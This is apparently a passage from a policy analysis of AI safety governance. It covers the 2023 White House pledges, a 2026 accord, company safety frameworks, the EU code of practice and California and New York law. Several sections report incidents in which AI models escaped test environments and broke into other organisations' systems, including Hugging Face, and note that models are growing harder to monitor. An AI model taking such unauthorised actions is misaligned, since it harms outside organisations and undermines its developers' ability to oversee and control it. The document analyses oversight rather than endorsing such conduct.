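The case for a legal defence is that it rewards careful companies without dictating their engineering. NIST concedes that using its framework will not, by itself, give an organisation the right incentives, and a defence could supply one. A defence can also keep up with the technology, as in Texas, where the law refers to the most recent version of the Profile, so a new edition would apply without another vote. In *Colorado Enacts Artificial Intelligence Law* (2024), the law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon described Colorado's presumptions and defence as "strong safe harbors", which suggests that lawyers expected their clients to value them.

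In Texas, the incentive to follow the framework is probably modest. The penalty for a violation that the company cannot cure is between $80,000 and $200,000. If a company thinks it has a 5% chance of one such violation in a year, a defence that always worked would save it at most $10,000 a year on average, which would not pay for much risk management. The saving would be larger if the company expected many violations or a continuing one, for which the penalty can reach $40,000 a day. But a company that follows no framework can still avoid the penalty for a curable violation by fixing it within 60 days of notice, and it can use the defence if it finds the problem through testing.

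The objection to the defence is that nobody can say what complying with NIST's framework means. Suppose a company adopts 25 of the framework's 72 outcomes. A judge could count them, but NIST says the framework is not a checklist. The judge could instead accept the company's selection, but then the company would be choosing its own test. NIST also acknowledges that experts have not agreed on robust and verifiable ways to measure AI risk, and that companies can game the measurements they use.

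Courts do apply standards without numbers, such as whether a driver took reasonable care. A judge could ask the two lenders for a dated record of their risk tolerance, the model's documented limits, their test results and the name of the person who can turn the model off. A third lender with none of these would clearly not have complied. The framework is therefore useful for identifying a company that did nothing. It cannot be used to distinguish Lender A from Lender B, because both would produce all four records. A judge who thought 100 wrongful refusals unreasonable would have to find a reason outside the framework.

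Agreed measurement methods would narrow this gap even if every company kept its own tolerance. If both lenders had to count wrongful refusals the same way and report their sample sizes, a judge could at least compare 26 with 80. NIST is revising the 2023 framework and could add such methods without setting a pass mark.

Colorado's new law largely avoids the problem by requiring a specific fall-back. If a company uses an automated system to help turn someone down, that person can ask for a human review. The reviewer must have training and the authority to overturn the decision, must consider the original evidence, and may not default to the system's output. An investigator can check most of these points without knowing the company's risk tolerance. But the company owes a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and only to people who ask. If half of the 80 applicants Lender B wrongly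 refused asked for a review, and the reviewers corrected every mistake in those cases, 40 would still go without a loan, which is more than Lender A wrongly refuses before any review.

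## Company pledges to the White House in 2023 and 2026

AI developers have made two sets of pledges to the White House, in 2023 under Joe Biden and in 2026 under Donald Trump. Named companies made these pledges in public, so anyone can compare them with what the companies later disclose, whereas a company can follow or ignore NIST's framework without telling anyone.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the first pledges in July 2023. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They made eight commitments:

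1. Have people inside and outside the company attack new models to find dangerous abilities and other risks.
2. Share information about risks with governments and other companies.
3. Protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that anyone would need to run a copy of the model.
4. Reward outsiders who report flaws.
5. Develop watermarks or similar ways to identify AI-made audio and images.
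6. Publish what models can do, where they fall short and what they are suitable for.
7. Prioritise research on risks to society.
8. Build AI for problems such as climate change and cancer, and help the public understand the technology.

The July text applied to models more powerful than GPT-4 and any other model then released, while the September text applied to models more powerful than the signing company's own best model. Power is a rough guide to risk, but neither text linked the amount of testing to how dangerous a model was.

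### Turning a promise into a yes or no

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on them. They accepted only evidence that the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024. None of the indicators covers a fall-back plan for a model that fails or proves dangerous.

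In the seventh commitment, for example, the companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", advancing safety research, advancing privacy and protecting children. Wang and colleagues split this sentence into four indicators and had to decide what "empowering" means, because the White House had not defined it. They gave a company the point if it named such a team and its documents indicated that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks, and only Google and Inflection earned it.

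The researchers could reasonably have chosen a different criterion, which would have changed the result. More companies would probably have passed if naming a team had been enough, and perhaps none would have if the team had needed a veto over product launches. "Protecting children" was even harder to assess. Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step, even when the company's other conduct worked against the goal. Meta earned the point for working with two child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

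Two of the researchers scored every indicator independently and agreed on 363 of the 480, or 75.6%. If each awarded points at the final rate of 53%, they would have agreed on about half by chance, so Cohen's kappa was roughly:

(0.756 − 0.502) / (1 − 0.502) ≈ 0.51

That is only moderate agreement between people who had worked on the same scoring rules. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the ambiguous wording of the commitments. The whole team discussed each disputed case and settled on a score.

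### What the scores show

The mean score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple came last with 13%, although it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

Some points were easy to earn. Eight companies made no audio or image models but still received full marks for watermarking. Without those 32 points, the mean score falls to 50%. All 16 companies also earned a point for joining a forum on safety practices, because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute.

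Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights. Wang and colleagues' abstract gives an average of 17%, with 11 companies scoring zero, but their tables give Palantir full marks, which raises the average to 23% and leaves 10 companies at zero. The commitment ranks last with either average. Some of the companies that scored zero largely do not develop models, so they may have had few weights to protect.

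### Why a zero may mean silence

A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence. Only the sixth commitment, on public reporting, included a promise to publish anything. A company might have excellent protection for its model weights and not disclose it, since describing the protection could help someone steal them.

Suppose eight of the 16 companies have a programme to detect employees who steal secrets, but only two of those eight mention it in public. The study would then give 14 companies a zero, including six that had kept their promise, and nobody outside the companies could tell which six.

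A company that publishes nothing comes much closer to breaching the pledge on public reporting. Only five of the 16 companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) earned the point for publishing safety evaluations. The other 11 still have possible defences, because companies could withhold results that would be irresponsible to publish, and did not have to report if they had released no model powerful enough to be covered.

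High scores also call for caution because the researchers relied on what companies wrote about themselves, so a company with good documentation but poor practice could score well. The researchers did reject some claims. For example, Salesforce received no point for its scheme to reward people who find security flaws because it did not specify that the scheme covered its AI systems.

### What companies would have done anyway

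Even a perfect score would not show that the pledge changed anything. OpenAI might have hired outside testers without the pledge, because an embarrassing failure would drive away customers. The researchers' automated search also covered what each company had done since the beginning of 2023, about six months before anyone signed, so a company could earn points for something it was already doing.

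Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, against 45% for those that signed in September. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for the safety of advanced AI, averaged 74%, against 41% for the rest. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better. As with other voluntary schemes, the firms that sign up may be the ones that were already careful.

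To measure the pledge's effect, researchers would have to score the same practices before and after signing, both at signatories and at similar companies that never signed. Nobody has done this for the 2023 commitments. If, for example, signatories' scores rose from 40% to 53% while the other companies' scores rose from 35% to 45%, the pledge would account for about three points of the 13-point rise.

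Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments be precise about the goal and the evidence that would show it was met, targeted at each company's role in the industry, and open to public verification. To help the public verify them, they suggest that companies publish a report six months after signing. They praise a web page on which Anthropic lists each of its commitments beside the action it took. Such a page gives outsiders specific claims to check, though it does not prove that the actions were adequate.

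### The Accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. Amazon and Microsoft, which were among the first to sign the 2023 pledges, did not sign the Accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the Accord followed disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI that their models had reached beyond test environments, in Anthropic's case into other organisations' systems.

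Each company promised four layers of control:

- internal controls to monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, and to keep it from hacking other systems
- an internal team to check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess the same controls
- an independent committee of the board of directors to receive reports from all of these people and make sure that the company fixes what they find

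The outside auditor has a narrow job. Under the text quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the auditor assesses whether controls "are operating as intended", and the company decides what it intends. Suppose one company designs a monitor to catch half of all hacking attempts by its model, and it catches half. A second company aims for 99% and achieves 95%. On a literal reading, the first monitor passes and the second fails, although the second is far better. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects more generally that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

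The Accord is also weak as a fall-back plan. It identifies who should act and requires companies to fix problems promptly, but it does not specify what should trigger stopping a model or define a safe state. The auditor has to test a shutdown only if the company has included one in its controls.

### The deadlines of December 2026

The Accord had no dates. On 3 December 2026 the White House published a set that it had agreed with the companies, listing Musk's SpaceX in place of xAI. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, gives them as follows:

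| What each company should do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Announce a roadmap, with dates, for its technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards of its own for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Aim to convene the independent board committee, which reviews compliance | 31 January 2027 |

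Auditors do not have to finish by any particular date. A company could sign a contract on 31 December, receive the first report two years later and still have met the deadline. The board committee only has to "aim" to meet in January, and may have no audit to discuss when it does. It is also odd that a company hires its auditor a month before it needs the standards the auditor would presumably apply.

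Judged by the recommendations of Wang and colleagues, the Accord is more precise than the 2023 text in one respect. Two scorers should agree on whether a company has an auditor by 31 December. But they could disagree about whether its controls are "robust", the companies' word, just as they could about whether a safety team is "empowered".

The Accord is not tailored to individual companies, so Nvidia, which mainly sells chips, made the same promises as OpenAI. But the promises fit the companies better than in 2023, when companies that largely did not develop models promised to protect model weights.

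There has been little progress on public verification. Auditors report to the board committee, and none of the four layers includes publishing their findings. Of the five December commitments, only the roadmap calls for an announcement. Under Wang and colleagues' suggestion, each company would publish a report by the end of March 2027 on what it had done.

### Who may audit, and to what standard

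The Accord does not define who counts as an independent auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that it also has no rules on conflicts of interest, so two developers could meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. An audit firm might help design a company's controls and then audit them. It might also agree to leave the most serious risks out of its report, and customers could mistake the favourable result for an endorsement of the whole system.

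Avani Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI audits. A rule requiring accreditation would bring her firm business and shut out unaccredited competitors. That is a good reason to be wary of her remedy, though she recommends accreditation only "where appropriate" and discloses her firm's interest. The gap itself is clear from the Accord's wording.

Her other proposals do not depend on accreditation. Auditors would disclose their commercial ties before starting, explain their methods, state what they left out and submit their work to outside review. These rules would help customers compare reports from different auditors, but auditors would still have an incentive to please the companies that pay them.

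It is also unclear what skills the job requires. An accountant can confirm that staff reviewed every alarm from a monitoring system, while a specialist in AI models might discover that the model can hack a website without setting off an alarm. Desai accepts that the work needs both kinds of expertise and that neither qualifies someone to assess everything. The Accord's phrase "auditor or evaluator" lets a company choose just one of the two.

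The signatories agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. These meetings could produce a common test, but the companies being audited would write it.

### When a false safety claim breaks the law

The Accord states no consequences for a company that ignores it, according to *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (The News International, 2026). Trump called the Accord "morally binding". Breaking it is still not an offence, although *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that in October the government's new AI task force told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

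A false statement about safety can violate federal consumer law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) must show that a claim or omission was likely to mislead reasonable consumers and was material, meaning likely to affect their choices. It need not prove that the company meant to deceive. In 2024 the FTC used this power against Evolv Technologies, which sold AI weapon scanners to schools. The agency alleged that Evolv had exaggerated the scanners' ability to detect weapons and ignore harmless objects. Evolv settled, and some schools gained the right to cancel their contracts.

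States have similar laws. Also in 2024, the Texas attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, whose software summarises patients' records for hospitals. Pieces had advertised a rate of severe errors below one in 100,000, and the attorney general considered this figure probably inaccurate. The company denied wrongdoing but agreed to explain how it calculates any such figure. Supporting the advertised rate with 95% confidence would take about 300,000 summaries without a severe error, by the calculation used for SMIRK's handover. The state would have had much less to test if Pieces had promised only "robust" accuracy.

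The largest cases of this kind concern ChatGPT. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general followed on 14 October. The states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not (Tech Policy Press, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). OpenAI says it has built strong protections for young users.

State laws differ, but each state will generally have to identify what OpenAI told the public, then show that it was likely to mislead and that it mattered to people deciding whether to use ChatGPT or let their children use it. A state usually does not have to prove that a particular family relied on the claim. A family suing for damages has a harder task because it must normally prove that OpenAI's conduct caused its loss.

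The same reasoning could apply to the Accord. If a company announced in January that an independent auditor had approved its controls, when it had only hired one, the claim would be false and easy to disprove. If the company said that it took safety seriously, a court would probably treat the statement as too vague to mislead anyone. The case over a broken promise would fall between these two in strength, and would be strongest if the company kept advertising a commitment it had stopped following.

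A regulator can demand internal documents, so it would not be limited by companies' silence as Wang and colleagues were. It is uncertain whether the FTC would do so. Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump left the FTC out when he listed the agencies that could deal with misuse of AI. Days later, he chose the FTC's chairman to help lead the AI task force, according to Ruberry (2026) in *Trump unveils AI task force*. The chairman attended the meeting that produced the December deadlines, so the FTC would be enforcing promises that its head had helped arrange.

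Securities law protects investors instead of users. Shareholders who sue for fraud have a difficult case to prove. They must show that the company knowingly or recklessly made a false or misleading statement about something important, that they relied on the statement when trading, and that they lost money because of it. In 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed a suit by shareholders who accused Tesla of overstating the safety of its self-driving technology, ruling that they had not adequately alleged fraud. Buyers have less to prove when the false statement is in the registration documents for a share offering, because they do not have to show that the company knew it was false.

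That matters for Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public when it signed the Accord. In its prospectus, the company warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). That warning would make it hard for investors to claim they were not told AI was dangerous, but it would not excuse a false statement that the company had already carried out an audit.

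Some suits do not depend on what a company claimed. OpenAI faces a class action over an incident in which its models hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Duball reports that the plaintiffs rely on California's law against unauthorised computer access and argue that OpenAI is liable even though the models acted autonomously. That law generally requires proof that the defendant knowingly gained access without permission, so the plaintiffs will have to connect the models' actions to something OpenAI knew. The Accord came after that incident, but in a future case a plaintiff could cite a company's promise to prevent hacking as evidence that the company knew of the danger.

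On the day of the December deadlines, the Justice Department issued guidance on how prosecutors will judge the compliance programmes of companies that develop or use AI. This gives them another way to take safety controls into account. EconoTimes' *Justice Department Sets Corporate Compliance Guidance for Super Intelligence* (2026) reports that officials highlighted real-time monitoring, independent testing and limits on what AI agents may do. The guidance matters only to companies that prosecutors are already examining, because it is not a general standard.

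All of these routes punish companies for a false statement or a separate offence, but not for breaking the pledge itself. They also give companies a reason to keep their promises vague, so a company's lawyers may well advise against the precise commitments that Wang and colleagues want.

### The defence of pledges

Pledges are quicker than legislation. The six companies had agreed on dates within ten weeks of signing, whereas Colorado passed its AI law in 2024 and replaced it before it applied. Congress was at an impasse when the companies signed. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president welcomed working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Pledges can also outlast a change of government. Biden's executive order on AI was gone by 2025. The 2023 commitments remained in place, but nobody was monitoring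 them.

Supporters can also present pledges as groundwork for law. The companies that signed in 2023 said they would follow their commitments until regulations on the same subjects took effect. The next year, 16 companies made further safety commitments in Seoul. The 2026 text says that turning its measures into law may eventually make sense. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both called the Accord a start. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, sounded more satisfied, saying the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

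A pledge can also take the place of a law. Trump still opposes federal legislation, and the Accord lets him respond to public concern without it. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) cites a September poll in which 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm.

The argument that the pledge lays the groundwork for a law is the better of the two, but it depends on lawmakers learning something from the pledge. If the auditors report only to company boards, Congress will know in 2027 that six companies hired auditors, but not which controls failed, how the auditors tested them or what a thorough audit costs. Congress would need all of that to write a good law.

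## Developers' own safety frameworks, before and after legal duties

A safety framework is a developer's statement of which AI capabilities it treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. Developers first wrote these frameworks voluntarily. EU and California law now impose duties relating to them, and New York law will do so in 2027.

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had each agreed to publish a safety framework. AGORA's archived copy of the text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI among them, along with firms from France, South Korea, China and the United Arab Emirates. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records the companies that joined later, which brought the total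 to 20.

According to the law firm Freshfields, each company promised to publish the thresholds at which it would consider a risk intolerable and explain how it would stay below them, before the next summit in France in early 2025. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not stay below its thresholds. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* reports that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio particularly welcomed this last promise. But each company chose its own thresholds and faced no penalty for missing the deadline or breaking that promise.

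### Thresholds, evaluations, safeguards and fall-backs

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is a fairly typical example. It is based on thresholds that describe capabilities that would make a model dangerous. In cybersecurity, OpenAI rates a model "High" if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for instance by automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target.

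An evaluation tests whether a model has reached the threshold. OpenAI might place the model in a simulated company network and see how far its attack gets. If the model has reached the threshold, OpenAI needs safeguards, such as a filter that blocks requests for attack code, or better protection against theft of the model's weights.

If the safeguards are not good enough, a developer can fall back on delaying a release, restricting the model to customers it has vetted, or withdrawing a model already on sale. At OpenAI's next level, "Critical", the April 2025 text commits the company to halting further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

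This gives the plan a trigger, several safe states and people to carry it out. It is weaker on testing, because OpenAI's framework does not call for withdrawal drills. A developer could run one by switching a model off for an hour and checking that its customers' software moves to an older model. Withdrawal also has no effect on weights that outsiders have already downloaded. Since the developer usually runs the evaluation that triggers the plan, a weak test can wrongly place a dangerous model below the threshold.

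### Promises to pause

By December 2025, METR, a US non-profit that evaluates AI models, had counted 12 companies with published frameworks. All 12 were among the 20 signatories of the Seoul commitments. The other eight had published no framework that METR counted, ten months after the deadline.

Several developers have also rewritten their frameworks. Anthropic's first, the Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, contained the clearest promise to pause training if models' capabilities outpaced the company's safety measures. Version 3, of 24 February 2026, dropped that unilateral promise. TIME reported that Anthropic would now delay development only if its leaders believed both that the company was ahead in the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told the magazine that stopping would not help anyone while competitors carried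 on. Version 3 also added regular public risk reports and a roadmap of safety goals.

OpenAI had made a similar change in April 2025. If another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, though it promises to say so publicly and to check that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

Kaplan's argument has some merit, because a careful company that stops alone may leave less careful companies to build the most powerful models. But Anthropic's new condition would not work well as a general rule. Only one company can lead at a time, so the rule would bind at most one developer even if all of them adopted it. If that company paused long enough to lose its lead, it would no longer have to pause.

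The remaining option is a pause that developers agree on together. Soares (2026) reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a pause so that safety research could catch up, and that the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed the idea, as did Elon Musk. None of the frameworks described here requires the developer that wrote it to join such a pause.

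### The EU code of practice

The EU AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale risks specific to such models. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Independent experts appointed by the European Commission then wrote a code of practice on how providers can meet these duties. The Commission published it on 10 July 2025.

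Signing the code is voluntary because it is only one way to show compliance, but the duties bind every provider of a covered model, including those that refuse to sign. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories get less paperwork and more legal certainty than providers who prove compliance by other methods. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) adds that they can expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. But the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) states that following the code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance, so it does not give the presumption of conformity that some European standards do.

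Kroet (2025) reported about 26 initial signatories. The Commission lists 21 signatories to the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright rules. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code would restrict innovation and went beyond the Act. The US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

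The safety chapter applies to few of the signatories. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting say they assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would fall under it. They also warn that hundreds of models might pass the 10²⁵ threshold within a few years, which would extend duties meant for the most advanced models to many ordinary ones.

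A signatory must write a framework and send it to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, without redactions and within five working days of confirming it. The framework sets "risk tiers", describes the safeguards each tier requires, and estimates when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest tier it has reached so far. Before putting a model on the market, the company goes through four steps:

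1. It identifies the systemic risks. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, lists four that every signatory must cover: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.
2. It analyses each risk, partly by testing the model.
3. It decides whether the risks are acceptable under its own tiers.
4. If they are not, it adds safeguards and starts again from the first step.

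The decision to develop, release or keep using a model depends on the third step. The Future of Life Institute (2025) compares this rule with the frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had in force in 2025. When a risk is unacceptable, the code's options include withholding, restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model, as they do in the voluntary frameworks.

A signatory must also review its framework at least every 12 months to check whether it is adequate and whether the company has followed it. It must do so sooner if a serious incident or near miss, involving its own model or a "similar" one, suggests that its models pose unacceptable risks. An accident at one developer can therefore oblige its competitors to review their frameworks. The signatory does this review itself, but the code generally requires independent outside evaluators for the model tests,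 with exceptions, including one for a company that searches for a qualified evaluator and cannot find one.

### What the Commission has done since August 2026

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026, a year after they began to apply. It can now demand documents and access to a model, require measures to reduce a risk, and have a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with an annual turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million.

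The AI Office prefers to start with informal talks, which it calls "technical compliance dialogues". The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* presents formal powers as the next step when talks are not enough. A regulation in force since 10 August (reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*) sets out how the Commission gains access to a model, appoints independent experts and conducts proceedings that may end in a fine.

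The European Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of the most advanced models received extra questions about systemic risk. According to Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026), the requests went to more than 30 recipients in the United States, Europe and Asia. The Commission left some developers out because it was already in close dialogue with them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026).

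By then the Commission had specific incidents to investigate. In July OpenAI had disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, and soon afterwards Anthropic had reported that a Claude model had entered the systems of three organisations during tests. On 11 September a Commission spokesman told reporters that providers should "get their house in order". Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously raised a possible recall over particular incidents.

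Constantin (2026), citing a Euronews report in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, writes that OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. On 9 October the Commission also convened a special meeting of its scientific panel to discuss models that had escaped control. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission also asked the two companies how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and what each company had changed in its risk assessment and security. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

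No fine, restriction or recall has followed so far. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, which could begin in December or slip to January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports the Commission's response that it had only requested information and was assessing the answers.

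A case could fail because the Act exempts research activities and both incidents happened during testing. Lawyers quoted in October doubted that the Act covers such incidents. Stanciuc reports that the Commission could respond that the incidents show a failure to assess risk during internal research. That argument would be easier to make about a model already on sale than about one still in development.

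The code is clearer here than the law. Signatories accept that they should assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, including during development before it reaches the market. By signing, OpenAI and Anthropic may therefore have promised to control risks that the Act does not require them to control. If a court took the narrow view of the Act, the Commission could not fine them for breaking that part of the code, because fines are for breaches of the Act.

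Staffing could also limit enforcement. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter wanted 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit. In 2026, Agence Europe reported that 40 of the Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. Fortune (2026) reported an additional 38 people to monitor AI companies, which would bring the number to 78 if all of them worked on safety. A Pour Demain report, cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, found the Office's projected staffing and budget inadequate for the enforcement ahead and recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. An open letter summarised by Uuk criticises basing the most demanding duties on what providers declare about themselves, and asks for staff and tools to verify claims about computing power and test results.

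### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. A developer is large if it has annual revenue above $500 million and has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. The law does not cover models trained with less computing power, even if they are dangerous.

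The framework must explain how the company sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, applies safeguards, uses outside assessors, protects its model weights and responds to serious incidents. A catastrophic risk is the risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The framework must also cover risks from models that the company uses only internally. Unlike the EU Act, California's law expressly includes a model that evades its developer's own oversight before release.

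The law lists the topics a framework must cover but lets the developer decide what to say about them. It does not set a threshold or require a developer to stop. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It also may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about how well it has followed the framework, though the law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity.

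New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, will apply from 1 January 2027. The bill legislators passed in June would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban, made the fines much smaller and brought the bill close to SB 53. New York's financial regulator will also have a new oversight office.

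| | Seoul commitments | EU AI Act and code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting date | May 2024 | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Who writes a framework | Companies that signed | Code signatories with the most advanced models; others may comply differently | Developers above the revenue and computing limits | Broadly the same developers as in California |
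| Who reads it | The public | The AI Office in full, the public at most in summary | The public, with some redactions | The public, with some redactions |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | None | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | None | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

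A company can write one document for several of these regimes. METR (2025) drafted a sample framework that draws on SB 53 and the EU code. Under this framework, a company compares its risk assessment with its tiers before deciding whether to develop, release or use a model.

The first public complaint under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a US watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had breached its own Preparedness Framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI was treating the model as "High" in cybersecurity. The Midas Project read the framework as requiring special safeguards for such a model, in case it pursued goals its developer did not intend, and said that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it read the framework as requiring those safeguards only if the model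 could also act autonomously over long periods. It said it was confident it had complied with the law. The Midas Project could ask the attorney general to investigate but could not sue under SB 53.

### Whether penalties reward vague rules

A common objection to laws like SB 53 is that they encourage developers to write vague rules for themselves, just as consumer law encourages vague pledges. Suppose one developer promises not to release a model with dangerous cyber skills until its filter blocks 99% of harmful requests, and another promises "safeguards appropriate to the risk". Both then release such models with filters that block 97%. The first has broken its framework and faces a penalty of up to $1 million, while the second can argue that 97% was appropriate.

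The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute gives the objection some support. The Midas Project could complain because OpenAI had written down a fairly specific rule, and OpenAI replied that the rule was not specific enough to mean what the Midas Project thought. A framework without any rule on the subject would have attracted no complaint. SB 53 requires frameworks to cover certain topics, so a company cannot omit thresholds altogether, but a loosely worded threshold still meets the requirement.

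Anthropic dropped its promise to pause less than two months after SB 53 took effect. The timing also fits the objection, but it is weak evidence because competition explains the change at least as well. Kaplan gave competition as the reason, and OpenAI had loosened its own framework five months before California's governor signed the law.

The small penalty also weakens the incentive to be vague. A model that brings in $1 billion a year earns about $2.7 million a day, so a single $1 million fine is less than the revenue lost to one day's delay. A company therefore has little reason to reword its framework to avoid the fine, but the fine is also unlikely to make it keep a promise that would delay a release. Larger penalties would deter more breaches, but they would also give companies more reason to use vague wording unless the law sets a minimum for what frameworks must contain.

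The EU code comes closer to setting a minimum. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* explains that a signatory must define measurable risk tiers in advance, based on what a model can do. It must also keep its framework at least "state-of-the-art" and send the AI Office a log of every change and the reasons for it. The Office can therefore object to an inadequate framework as well as to a breach of one. In the invented example, it could ask the second developer to define "appropriate" as a number.

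This solves only part of the problem. "State-of-the-art" depends on what other developers do, so the standard may fall if they all weaken their frameworks. The code also lets each company decide which risks are acceptable. But companies have less reason to write a poor rule when a regulator can ask for a better one, so the objection is much stronger against California's law than against the EU's.

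### Evaluators inside the companies

A company can also misapply a clear rule by measuring the wrong thing or judging the result too leniently. In November 2026, METR found a possible example in a risk report that Anthropic had published that August. The report discussed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and METR concluded that it understated the acceleration.

METR, which had seen internal data, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and thought that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. At that rate, the 12 months the EU code allows between reviews would bring as much progress on such tasks as two years did in the earlier period.

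On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its planned share sale that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The threshold applies whether the company has observed the speed-up or only expects it. Anthropic based its statement on expected future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

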